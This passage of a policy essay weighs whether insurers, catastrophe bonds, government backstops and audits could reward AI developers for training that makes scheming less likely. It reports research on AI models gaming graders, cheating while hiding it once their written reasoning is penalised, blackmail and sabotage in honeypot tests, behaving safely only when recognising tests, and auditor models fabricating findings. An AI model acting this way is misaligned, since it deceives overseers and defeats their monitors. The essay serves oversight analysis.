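Trout reports that the rating agrees fairly well with the NRC's reports and with a private safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body. This is good evidence that inspectors can tell which plants are well run, but weaker evidence that the surcharges made any plant safer, since the NRC and INPO were also pressing for improvements. ANI's members have become confident enough to pass less of the risk to reinsurers, but ANI's maximum payout, adjusted for inflation, is not much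 higher than it was in 1957.

A mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures the plants themselves, and its members must belong to INPO. INPO also inspects plants and can put strong pressure on their managers. Trout describes a utility that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. A similar body for AI could tell a developer's board that managers had rejected a safer training method to meet a launch date. In the hospital case, nobody outside the company would have learned of such a decision until the lawsuit.

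Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest that AI developers could likewise share any liability that would bankrupt one of them, which would give each company a reason to police the others. (AIUC led this work, with co-authors from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, not all of whom endorse every claim.) But sharing liability also reduces what the company at fault has to pay. In the $10 billion accident, the operator that caused it pays the same $100 million per reactor as everyone else. That operator also loses a very expensive plant, whereas a developer whose model disabled a chain of hospitals would still have its data centres and most of its customers.

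The AI industry is also much smaller and more competitive. Five developers would have to put up $3 billion each to match the reactors' $15 billion. Most American utilities had their own territories when INPO began, so they lost little by letting each other's engineers into their plants. Trout suggests AI developers could lend engineers to their mutual in the same way, but those engineers would see how their employer's closest rivals train their models. He argues a mutual would be independent enough to act as a check because no single member controls its board. That protects it from one reckless member, but not if all five prefer rules that cost them little, so the government would have to keep the joint underwriting association as a credible threat.

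### What an AI inspector could find

An ANI engineer can find a badly maintained backup pump, explain how it might contribute to a meltdown and check later whether the operator has fixed it. An inspector of AI training would need to be able to do the same with faults in the training process.

The closest equivalent is probably training pressure on a model's written reasoning. An inspector with access to the grader's code and the training logs could check whether the grader had scored the reasoning, and would usually get a clear yes or no. OpenAI has accidentally let a grader do this, so an inspection might well find the mistake, and a developer could correct it before the next run.

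The other costly training choices would be harder to inspect. An inspector could see from the logs how much reinforcement learning a developer had used, but nobody has established how much is too much. The inspector could also confirm that a developer had trained its model on the reasons for good behaviour, but not that this training had generalised to situations the tests didn't cover. A delayed release might mean that the developer had retrained the model for safety or that it was short of chips.

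Trout and colleagues propose that insurers price coverage for AI agents using performance tests and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, as a substitute for claims data. This should work well for errors such as misquoted prices, but a scheming model that recognised the tests could behave safely during them, and its developer could then get a discount despite the risk.

Even with a clear finding, an insurer would not know what premium to charge. Nuclear engineers can trace how a failed pump might lead to a meltdown and estimate the chance of each step, but there is no comparable model of how training pressure on an AI model's written reasoning might lead to a catastrophe. Trout, Dattani and Kvist concede that frontier AI lacks sophisticated risk modelling.

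The insurer could avoid the problem by refusing to cover developers that break a rule, as cyber insurers do with customers that don't use multi-factor authentication. A ban on grading written reasoning would suit this approach because compliance is fairly easy to check. A compulsory insurer with no competitors could even impose a burdensome rule, such as a limit on reinforcement learning. Every developer under the mandate would face the same limit, so none would fall behind the others, though all might fall behind developers abroad.

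### Catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil would raise the money from investors instead of insurers. Insurers already raise money this way for hurricanes and earthquakes by selling catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs.

An AI developer would set up a separate company to issue the bond. Suppose investors buy it for $100 million. The company keeps their money in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly fee, called a coupon, for bearing the risk. If no catastrophe happens before the bond ends, the investors get their money back. If one does, some or all of the $100 million goes towards the damage. Because the money is set aside from the start, this compensation doesn't depend on whether an insurer can pay.

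Most of the difficulty is in defining the catastrophe. Reti and Weil discuss three possible triggers:

- A court awards damages against the developer. This is accurate but slow. In a negligence suit it might never happen, even after a disaster, because the victims might be unable to prove fault.
- A measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. This is much faster, but someone has to choose in advance an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe.
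- Losses from AI across the whole industry pass a set total. Nobody then has to prove whose model was responsible.

They think early bonds might combine two of these, with a measurable event freezing the money until a court confirms who is liable.

The industry-wide trigger has a serious drawback, which Reti and Weil acknowledge. If five developers share the cost of any failure, each pays only part of the cost of its own mistakes, and careful developers help pay for careless ones' mistakes. To offset this, they would add a surcharge for developers with worse scores on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", which would rate each developer's safety practices much as credit ratings rate borrowers. They expect evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research to supply some of the material for the index.

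The index would then be the main reason for a developer to train more safely. If a good score cut a developer's rate from 14% to 10%, the developer would save $4 million a year on $100 million of cover, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. Safer training would bring that saving only if the index gave credit for costly training choices. An index based on tests and published policies could give the same score to two developers that trained their models very differently.

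Reti and Weil estimate what the bonds would cost and how much they could cover. They assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year. Past catastrophe bonds have paid roughly two to five times the expected loss, and more when the risk was new or poorly understood, so for AI they use a multiple of 4 to 6 and add it to the expected loss itself:

yearly cost = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the cover

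They then suppose that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million in total. That would pay for about $350 million of cover at an annual rate of 14%, or $500 million at 10%.

The developers would pay $50 million a year for protection that pays out $7 million to $10 million in an average year. Most of the price compensates for how little anyone knows about the risk. The 2% expected loss is also assumed rather than measured. If it were 4%, the same calculation would put the yearly cost at 20% to 28%, and $50 million would buy only about $180 million to $250 million of cover.

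Even $500 million only matches the private insurance for one nuclear site. Reti and Weil call their estimate a floor and think wider participation and government mandates could raise it to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. That would still not have covered the losses from the NotPetya attack.

Investors may not want AI catastrophe bonds either. Hurricane bonds appeal to them partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, whereas an AI catastrophe would probably make AI shares fall just as the bondholders lost their money. Reti and Weil reply that investors could offset their losses by betting against technology shares. Hedge funds could do this, but these bets lose money when shares rise, so investors would want a higher coupon to compensate.

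If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, Reti and Weil say, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors couldn't understand what they were being offered. Trout and colleagues make a similar point. Frontier developers know much more about the risk than anyone else, so someone would still have to do the costly work of assessing it before a bond could be sold, and bonds can't replace standards, underwriting and audits. They also note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, because having all the money ready in advance is expensive. (Weil is among that report's listed authors.)

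### The government as insurer of last resort

No private arrangement could pay for a loss on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic. Trout proposed in 2024 that the government cover such losses and charge developers for the coverage. Any company training a model above a certain size would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. Charging for each run has the advantage that the fee could influence how the developer trains the model, before any harm is done.

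The fee has to depend on the risk, and Trout criticises the nuclear scheme because the government used to charge each plant a fee based only on its maximum power output. A utility could lower its fee by building a smaller reactor, but not by running it more carefully.

The government would survey experts each year, including developers, about how likely various disasters were, instead of inspecting developers. To discourage lying, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say, and experts earn a bonus if their answer proves more common than the group predicted. People tend to see their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so an expert who believes a disaster is likely will expect that answer to be more common than the group predicts. Telling the truth therefore gives the best chance of a bonus, as long as most of the others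 are honest too.

Developers would still be tempted to understate the risk, because low estimates would reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, fining developers that collude, and making sure most respondents are independent. The survey would also let developers share what they know without revealing secrets. For example, an engineer worried about a new training method could raise her estimate without describing the method.

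But the scheme as described might not reward safer training. Trout recommends basing the fee on "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. In his sample question, experts estimate how likely a model trained with a given amount of effective compute is to cause a disaster. Two developers that used the same amount could then pay the same fee, even if only one had restricted its reinforcement learning. This is close to the fault he found in the nuclear fee. He does mention individual fees, so the survey could perhaps cover particular developers or methods, but the independent experts would then need to know how each model was trained.

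The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they wanted, and the government would add more when several developers supported the same project. Under the usual formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. Research into better methods could make costly training choices cheaper, even if the fee did not depend on those choices.

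The September 2026 CSIS report, by Gregory Allen, proposes a more conventional scheme. Congress would design a federal backstop now but wait to put it into effect until there was enough data on AI losses to calibrate it. As with nuclear power, developers and their insurers would pay first and the industry as a whole would pay next, so that both kept a reason to prevent disasters. Allen mentions about $500 million for the first layer and tens of billions for the second, citing Trout and colleagues. In their report, though, the $500 million is the nuclear figure, and they call the proportions of their AI version illustrative. (Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed AI verifiers, funded Allen's report.)

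Allen wants Congress to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and which official decides. He cites Merck's dispute with its insurers over the NotPetya attack as a warning of what happens otherwise. The dispute involved about $1.4 billion and was settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

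Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about whether AI is insurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because a private market will develop as it did for cyber risks. Allen replies that the backstop would then never pay out and so would cost nothing. The Treasury would indeed spend nothing, but a promise to pay for disasters can make companies less careful long before anyone collects on it.

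Congress created the federal terrorism insurance programme after the September 11 attacks, when insurers stopped covering terrorism and major building projects halted. Trout and colleagues describe the programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Trout expects funds like the one for oil spills to produce the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance. That fund relies mainly on a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same tax per barrel as a careless one.

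The best argument for a government backstop is that developers already have an implicit one for free. No government can credibly promise to abandon the victims of a disaster or let a vital industry collapse, so taxpayers bear much of the risk anyway. If the government made the backstop explicit, it could ask for something in return, and Trout and colleagues suggest premiums, security requirements and disclosure. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of frontier models, which no private evaluator could produce.

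Congress could go further and require developers not to shape their models' written reasoning during training, or to give inspectors their training logs. Nobody would have to work out how much either condition was worth. But Congress could impose the same conditions by ordinary regulation, without promising to pay for anything.

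## The case that insurance will not make AI safer

Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, think governments should regulate AI developers directly instead of waiting for insurers to do it. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), they accept that insurance may help AI companies absorb the cost of lawsuits. But they doubt it will make AI much safer, because they think cyber insurers have largely failed to improve their customers' computer security despite two decades of trying.

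### How insurance can hide the reward for safety

Companies usually insure against large liabilities. Once a developer is insured, it benefits from reducing its expected damages only if the insurer passes on the saving.

Insurance takes away a reward for safety that liability alone would give if its pricing ignores how safe each developer is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strictly liable developer expects to pay $40 million a year in damages, and that a safer training method would halve this. Without insurance, the method saves the developer $20 million a year. Now suppose an insurer covers all the damages and charges every AI company 0.5% of its revenue. A developer with revenue of $10 billion pays $50 million whether or not it uses the method, and the insurer keeps the $20 million saving. Schwarcz and Wolff likewise argue that when companies invest in safety, the benefit goes mainly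 to their insurers.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to price AI in this way because better assessments are expensive. Revenue and sector are easy to find out, and may predict losses well enough to keep an insurer solvent. A real assessment needs specialists most insurers don't employ. It also often needs intrusive access to the customer's systems, as Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) notes of cyber risks. Brokers and customers press insurers to keep assessments light, and a customer that dislikes a thorough inspection can go to a competitor. Even a successful inspection may not be profitable, because if the insurer offers a discount to a developer it finds unusually safe, a competitor can undercut the offer without inspecting anything.

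Some AI insurance is already sold without anyone evaluating how the model behaves. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, technology companies can buy standard professional cover from Vouch, Hartford or Hiscox with an AI clause added. The price depends on revenue, headcount, sector and past claims. AIUC requires an audit and tests, but its standard barely covers training.

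The argument is weaker for frontier developers under their current insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover, a small part of what it might owe after a disaster, so it would bear most of a large loss itself until it ran out of money. Schwarcz and Wolff also expect insurers to exclude some AI catastrophes or limit how much cover they sell. Their argument would matter more if lawmakers made catastrophe insurance compulsory, because insurers would bear much more of the developers' liability.

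### What governments hoped cyber insurers would do

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal information. Customers who learned that thieves had their data began to sue, and insurers began to sell cover for the lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute that put a breached company's average legal costs at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying the victims.

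In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurers would improve computer security as they had improved fire safety by encouraging the use of sprinklers. Insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, then offer discounts to persuade customers to adopt them. They could also change their requirements at each annual renewal, much faster than a government could change a regulation.

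The cyber insurance market did grow, and NAIC's *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report*, from the association of American state insurance regulators, counts about 4.4 million policies in 2024. But Schwarcz and Wolff write that insurers mostly used long questionnaires instead of inspecting their customers' systems. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers then set the premium by revenue and sector.

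Insurers were also slow to see new threats. In 2019 and 2020 they faced an unexpected surge in claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. More recently, according to Trout, they have agreed on a few controls that customers must have, including multi-factor authentication and software that detects intrusions on individual computers.

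Cyber insurers' pricing may have been slightly less crude than Schwarcz and Wolff suggest. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019), which draws on interviews with underwriters and on American regulatory filings, found that premiums did depend on a customer's security, although applicants could exaggerate how secure they were. But Pain and Romanosky (2026) find that insurers still struggle to tell customers apart precisely, so their terms do not always give companies with weak security a strong reason to improve. They were writing for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body with little motive to exaggerate this weakness. Schwarcz and Wolff's claim that insurers tell companies "the premiums will stay the same" is probably too strong, but their general description of the market seems right.

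### Whether insured companies became more secure

In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, cited by Pain and Romanosky, 76% of companies said they had increased their security spending in order to apply for cyber insurance. This is good evidence that applying for insurance changes what companies do, but weaker evidence that it makes them safer, because the companies were reporting on themselves and may have spent some of the money on whatever the application questionnaire asked about.

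A better test compares insured companies with similar uninsured ones. *MythBusters*, from the insurance broker Marsh, describes such a study, which Marsh ran with the University of St. Gallen. It used more than ten years of records on Marsh clients with revenue below $1 billion, some of which bought cyber insurance during that time and some of which never did. The researchers matched buyers with non-buyers whose ransomware risk had followed similar trends before the purchase. They adjusted for revenue, number of employees, industry and location, and compared how often the two groups were attacked afterwards. They found no evidence that buying insurance increased the risk of an attack.

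Marsh, which sells insurance, studied whether criminals target insured companies and reported in its title that buying cover "doesn't change your risk". This result weakens the hope that insurers prevent attacks, because attacks on their customers should have fallen noticeably if insurers had made them much more secure. However, a small improvement could still be lost in statistical noise, or insured companies might attract more attempts and repel more of them. The study did not measure anyone's security practices, and Marsh has left the severity of attacks for later research.

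Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that among the insurer Coalition's more than 100,000 policyholders, the claims rate rose by 3% in 2025, to 1.54%, while the average claim fell by 19%, to $116,000. Coalition attributes the drop in claim size to better security and faster responses to attacks. But it has no uninsured group for comparison, so the average loss might have fallen just as much without insurance.

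Recamara, in *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*, describes a Marsh study of 12 precautions that insurers ask about. Companies that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to suffer a serious one. That gives insurers a good reason to ask about rehearsals, but companies that rehearse are probably careful in other ways too, and the figure doesn't show that an insurer persuaded any of them to start rehearsing.

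Insurers may have done more to limit the damage from cyberattacks than to prevent them. Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Lost*, found that insurers arrange teams of investigators in advance, typically at a discount of about 30%, which especially helps companies with no plan of their own. An AI insurer could likewise help a hospital shut down a dangerous model and restore its equipment. This might save many lives, but it would not give the developer a reason to train the model differently.

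### Why companies avoid written findings

Insurers were supposed to learn from their customers' accidents, but the lawyers they supply often prevent this. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. Of 23 lawyers asked how they handle breaches, none always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to write one.

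The reason is that plaintiffs can demand a company's documents. Communications with a lawyer are usually exempt, so companies let lawyers hire and direct the investigators. But courts have sometimes ordered companies to hand over the investigators' reports anyway, as in a case against the bank Capital One. One lawyer told Woods and colleagues that about 75% of his investigations produced a written report before that ruling, and that fewer than 25% do now.

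Insurers mostly accept this because it helps defend their customers in court. According to Woods and colleagues, one of the largest American cyber insurers sees an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. The insurer therefore has trouble finding out which missing precaution led to a claim, something officials in 2012 thought insurers would be good at.

A developer that suspects its own model of scheming is similarly tempted not to investigate. Suppose the developer in the hospital case had noticed some odd behaviour before release, and a proper investigation would have taken six weeks. If the investigation had found nothing, the release would have been six weeks late. If it had found evidence of a hidden aim, the developer would have had to retrain the model or release it with a damning document in its files. By not investigating, the developer could release the model on time and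 avoid creating that document. Even if the developer did investigate, a cautious lawyer might advise the safety team to brief managers orally and not put its recommendations in writing. One lawyer in the interviews worried about investigators listing nine improvements when the client would make only three.

The research on cyberattacks also gives some reason to doubt that developers would stop investigating. Checking a model before release is more like testing a network before a breach than investigating the breach afterwards. Most of Schwarcz and colleagues' interviewees thought that fear of lawsuits did little to deter companies from such tests, because the benefits of better security far outweighed the legal risk. Some lawyers did, however, tone down alarming results or keep them in draft.

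But a company that finds a hole in its network mainly protects itself, while a developer that finds scheming in its model may mainly protect strangers. Fixing the problem could also delay the developer by months, so fear of lawsuits might deter it more from looking. Developers now publish some unflattering findings, such as OpenAI's work with Apollo Research on how the o3 model learned to please its grader. They might become more guarded once a plaintiff used such a study against one of them, as lawyers did after the Capital One ruling.

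Strict liability would reduce this problem, because what the developer knew would then matter mainly for punitive damages. Trout also recommends disclosure rules, which he says have made it harder for cyber insurers and their customers to hide damaging incidents. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim. Insurers would learn from these reports, but under negligence law a report might contain evidence that increases what the insurer has to pay.

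### An older debate about insurers as regulators

Legal scholars debated whether insurers can regulate their customers long before anyone applied the question to frontier AI. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers to regulators because both must estimate how harm arises and decide which precautions are worthwhile. Ten years later, Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz disputed the optimistic view in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*. As Trout describes the debate, optimists cite insurers that enforced safety codes, paid for research and even lobbied for stricter laws, while skeptics cite insurers that charged too little to win customers, failed to work together, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

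Workers' compensation is one of the optimists' best examples, but it gave insurers an easier task than AI would. In the 1910s, American laws made employers clearly responsible for workplace injuries, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injuries were common enough to study, and inspectors could see hazards such as a machine without a guard. Trout reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, but better technology contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to insurers.

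Cyber insurers have plenty of claims to study, but the causes of losses are harder to see than in factories, and attackers adapt. Insurers would find AI scheming even harder to understand because they would have no claims to learn from. Abraham and Schwarcz's pessimism therefore seems more relevant than insurers' success with factories.

Cyber insurance is a poor test of Trout's view that insurers work harder when one customer could cost them a great deal. American insurers received nearly 50,000 cyber claims in 2024 and compete for millions of customers, most of whom could never cost them very much. Schwarcz and Wolff's argument about competition would not apply to the mutual Trout proposes, because it would have no competitors. But the mutual would still lack data and face disagreement over which precautions work.

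### Requiring a precaution without pricing it

Trout's most useful reply to Schwarcz and Wolff is that insurers can require a precaution, as they did with multi-factor authentication, without working out how large a discount to give for it. They only have to be confident that it is worth having. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers can also check after a loss whether the customer kept the precaution in place. Cybersecurity Dive reports that disputes over claims often centre on whether the customer had maintained its security practices, particularly multi-factor authentication.

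An insurance requirement can have much more influence than a discount. In the earlier example, the safer training method saved at most $20 million a year in damages. If the method cost the developer $200 million a year in lost performance, a discount equal to the whole saving would not make it worthwhile. But if the law required insurance and no insurer would cover a developer that rejected the method, the developer would be risking its $10 billion of revenue and would almost certainly adopt the method.

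Requiring a precaution as a condition of cover works only if the developer cannot avoid the requirement. Multi-factor authentication is cheap, so few customers would drop their insurance to avoid it. A developer asked to give up $200 million would look for a less demanding insurer or go without cover, unless the law or its customers required insurance. The insurer also has to choose the right precaution. Schwarcz and Wolff warn that insurers may instead require symbolic safeguards that mainly help a company defend itself in court. A developer that did more than the insurer required would also get no extra reward.

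Trout also replies that even crude premiums restrain the industry, because they rise with activity. Economists distinguish how much someone does a risky thing (activity) from how cautiously he does it (care). For a driver, activity is the number of miles he drives, and care is how safely he drives each mile.

Premiums that reduce developers' activity would lead to fewer risky models, and so fewer chances of a catastrophe, but they would do very little to reward a costly training choice. If restricting reinforcement learning cost a developer $200 million in revenue, a premium of 0.5% of revenue would fall by only $1 million. A premium based on computing power could even discourage safer training, because retraining a suspicious model uses more computing power than releasing it unchanged.

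Trout adds that the industry as a whole would have a stronger incentive to show that its technology was safe. However, if one developer's safer training lowered everyone's premiums, that developer would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors, as already happens with safety research.

### Rules and audits before harm occurs

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require companies to report harm caused by AI, and to test and audit their systems before a disaster. They admit this will be extremely difficult, since regulators know little more than insurers about which safeguards work. But a regulator can compel companies to disclose information and doesn't have to worry about losing customers.

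Schwarcz and Wolff fear that faith in insurers will delay such rules, as they think it did in cybersecurity. Congress did not pass a general reporting law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, twenty years after California passed its law on data breaches, and the federal law had still not taken effect when they wrote in 2025. They argue that if reporting had begun twenty years earlier, everyone would know much more about which defences work, and cyber insurance would be better.

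Private oversight could displace government regulation of AI in the same way. In July 2026, Weil noted growing support for letting private organisations govern frontier AI instead of a government regulator, though the leading proposals rely on licensed verifiers rather than insurers. Lawmakers who require catastrophe insurance might feel they have dealt with the problem, even if insurers base every premium on revenue.

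This has not happened in the states so far. California, New York and Illinois all passed reporting laws while many insurers were withdrawing from AI. Trout does not present insurance as a substitute for such laws either. He calls California's SB 53 a step in the right direction and wants insurers to standardise and share data on incidents. Insurers have sometimes asked for stricter regulation themselves, as when car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. The danger would be greater if Congress treated compulsory insurance as a reason to override the state laws, because insurers would lose some of the information they need to do better than they did with cyberattacks.

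## Whether outsiders can verify how a model was trained

An insurer that wants to reward safer training has to find out what the developer did and whether that made scheming less likely. It could read all the training records without learning whether the method works, or be convinced that a method works without being able to tell which developers use it.

Finding out what the developer did is mainly a problem for auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits that draw on developers' private information. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits but does not carry them out. AIUC, which would find it easier to sell insurance if such audits became common, is one of AVERI's funders, according to The Decoder. Two AIUC staff are among the paper's many authors, not all of whom endorse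 every claim.

### The evidence each choice leaves

Some training choices leave signs in the finished model, while others leave evidence only in the company's records or its staff's memories. The table applies this distinction to the four costly training choices.

| Training choice | Finished model | Training records | Known only to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving written reasoning alone | Readable reasoning, which is a weak sign | What the grader received and scored | Whether anyone noticed a mistake and let it pass |
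| Limiting reinforcement learning | Almost nothing | The amount and kind of training | How much the developer would otherwise have done |
| Training on reasons | Better explanations of its decisions | The datasets and how the developer made them | Which versions the developer tried and dropped |
| Delaying a release to retrain | Nothing | Extra training runs and their dates | Why the release was late |

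The finished model is the easiest thing for outsiders to examine. Developers increasingly audit one AI model with another, which puts the target through many staged conversations and looks for behaviour its developer did not intend. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, cite a benchmark on which the auditing systems that developers use largely failed against models hardened to resist them. They trained a better auditor, but in early attempts it learned to fabricate alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established, faults that would make an auditor's reports a poor basis for setting insurance premiums.

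An auditor that found bad behaviour might still be unable to trace it to a training choice. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models can go through identical final training and still adopt different values, because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. An insurer that saw only the records of the final stage would have seen no difference between the two models.

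The records also need to be detailed. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. Before the training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. The model misbehaved in about 1% of tests when trained on the rewritten advice and in 19% when trained on the original advice. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had trained its model on ethical advice would have found no difference between the two versions.

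A developer's staff know things about training that may never be recorded, such as why a run ended early. Suppose a developer planned ten weeks of reinforcement learning and stopped after six. The logs would show six weeks of training, but perhaps not whether the developer stopped because it was worried about scheming or because the model had stopped improving. If the model had stopped improving, an insurance discount for restraint would reward the developer for something it was going to do anyway.

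### What an auditor can confirm

According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, outside testers typically get only the interface that the public uses, and rarely see training data, code or training documentation. Developers' own reports do not supply the missing information. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has about one page on model training out of more than 90.

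Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 is the best current practice, which The Decoder describes as limited outside testing with restricted access to the model. An auditor at this level could report how often the model misbehaved in tests, but would have to rely on the developer's account of how the model was trained.

Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The auditor sees more private information and relies less on the company's statements. Depending on the level, the auditor could examine the inside of the model, the training process, how the company allocates computing power, and its governance records, and could also have access to its staff. With the grader's code and the training logs, an auditor could make the same checks as the AI inspector described earlier. The auditor might also learn the reason for a delay from the minutes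 of a launch meeting.

At this level, the auditor still has to trust that the records are genuine. A dishonest developer could hand over the logs of one training run and release a model from another. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and Brundage and colleagues say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses part of this problem with a method for checking a developer's training record. The developer saves copies of its model at regular points during training and records the data and code it used between them. A verifier repeats a few stretches of the training and checks that each result closely matches the next saved copy. If the developer trained on something it left out of the record, the results should not match.

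Suppose a developer divides its training run into 1,000 stretches and secretly penalises the model's reasoning in 50 of them. An auditor that repeats 20 random stretches has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 50, for about 2% of the cost of the original training. Reinforcement learning makes the check harder because the model produces much of its own training material. The developer would also have to save the model's attempts and the grader's scores.

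Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models. They want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, and each new release to trigger a new review. An insurer that sells yearly policies would need the right to review the model again after each major training run.

A developer can grant this kind of access voluntarily. Højmark and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation company Apollo Research, studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from partway through its training. But OpenAI staff were co-authors, and a developer with something to hide would be less likely to volunteer. Brundage and colleagues also worry that if only some companies agree to audits, responsible developers will bear the cost while the weakest ones avoid scrutiny. An insurance discount could offset some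 of that cost if the audit examined training.

### An honest answer that is wrong

The easiest check is to ask the developer, but even an honest developer can get the answer wrong. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, in the small Google training run mentioned earlier, a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning by mistake. Open discussion of shortcuts dropped by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them more than tripled.

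According to Google's full report, as quoted by Cheng, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, so the model was probably cheating more while writing about it much less. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. A monitor that relied on the model's written admissions would have missed about one cheat in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end.

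No released model came from this run. But if an insurance application had asked Google at the time whether it penalised its models' reasoning, an employee could have answered "no" in good faith, because Google's policy is not to. Other staff would have believed the same thing, so interviews would have supported the wrong answer. To find the error, an auditor would have had to check what the grader was scoring.

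OpenAI has made a mistake similar to Google's. Both companies found and disclosed their own errors, which is reassuring about their honesty, but the errors show that a developer's sincere statement is not enough to establish how a model was trained.

### Whether the safer choice helps

Even an insurer that could see everything about how a model was trained would still need to know which training choices deserve a discount. Three pieces of research from 2026 show how difficult that is.

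Kutasov and colleagues tested models with "honeypots", staged situations that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to the temptation 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI model resisting temptation in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the model reasoning well about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

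Training on honeypot-like situations greatly reduced misbehaviour in the honeypot tests, but not in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Training on advice about ethical dilemmas matched the honeypot result with far less data and also did best in the audits. A released model showed a similar difference. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypot-like situations, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

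Højmark and colleagues studied whether reinforcement learning makes a model give more weight to what its grader rewards than to what its developer prefers. They trained two copies of a model, each on a large set of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

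For an early version of o3, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. For a version from late in its reinforcement learning run, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the grader's supposed preference had come to matter much more. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 percentage points to 86.

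These results favour limiting reinforcement learning, but an insurer cannot tell from them by how much. The versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the finished product may have behaved better. The effect may also not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), the blogger vigji reported failing to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with public copies from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it casts only modest doubt on the result for o3.

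A third paper, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as working out what the grader rewards. That strategy earns a reward on almost every task, so it is reinforced more often than a trick that helps with only one kind of task.

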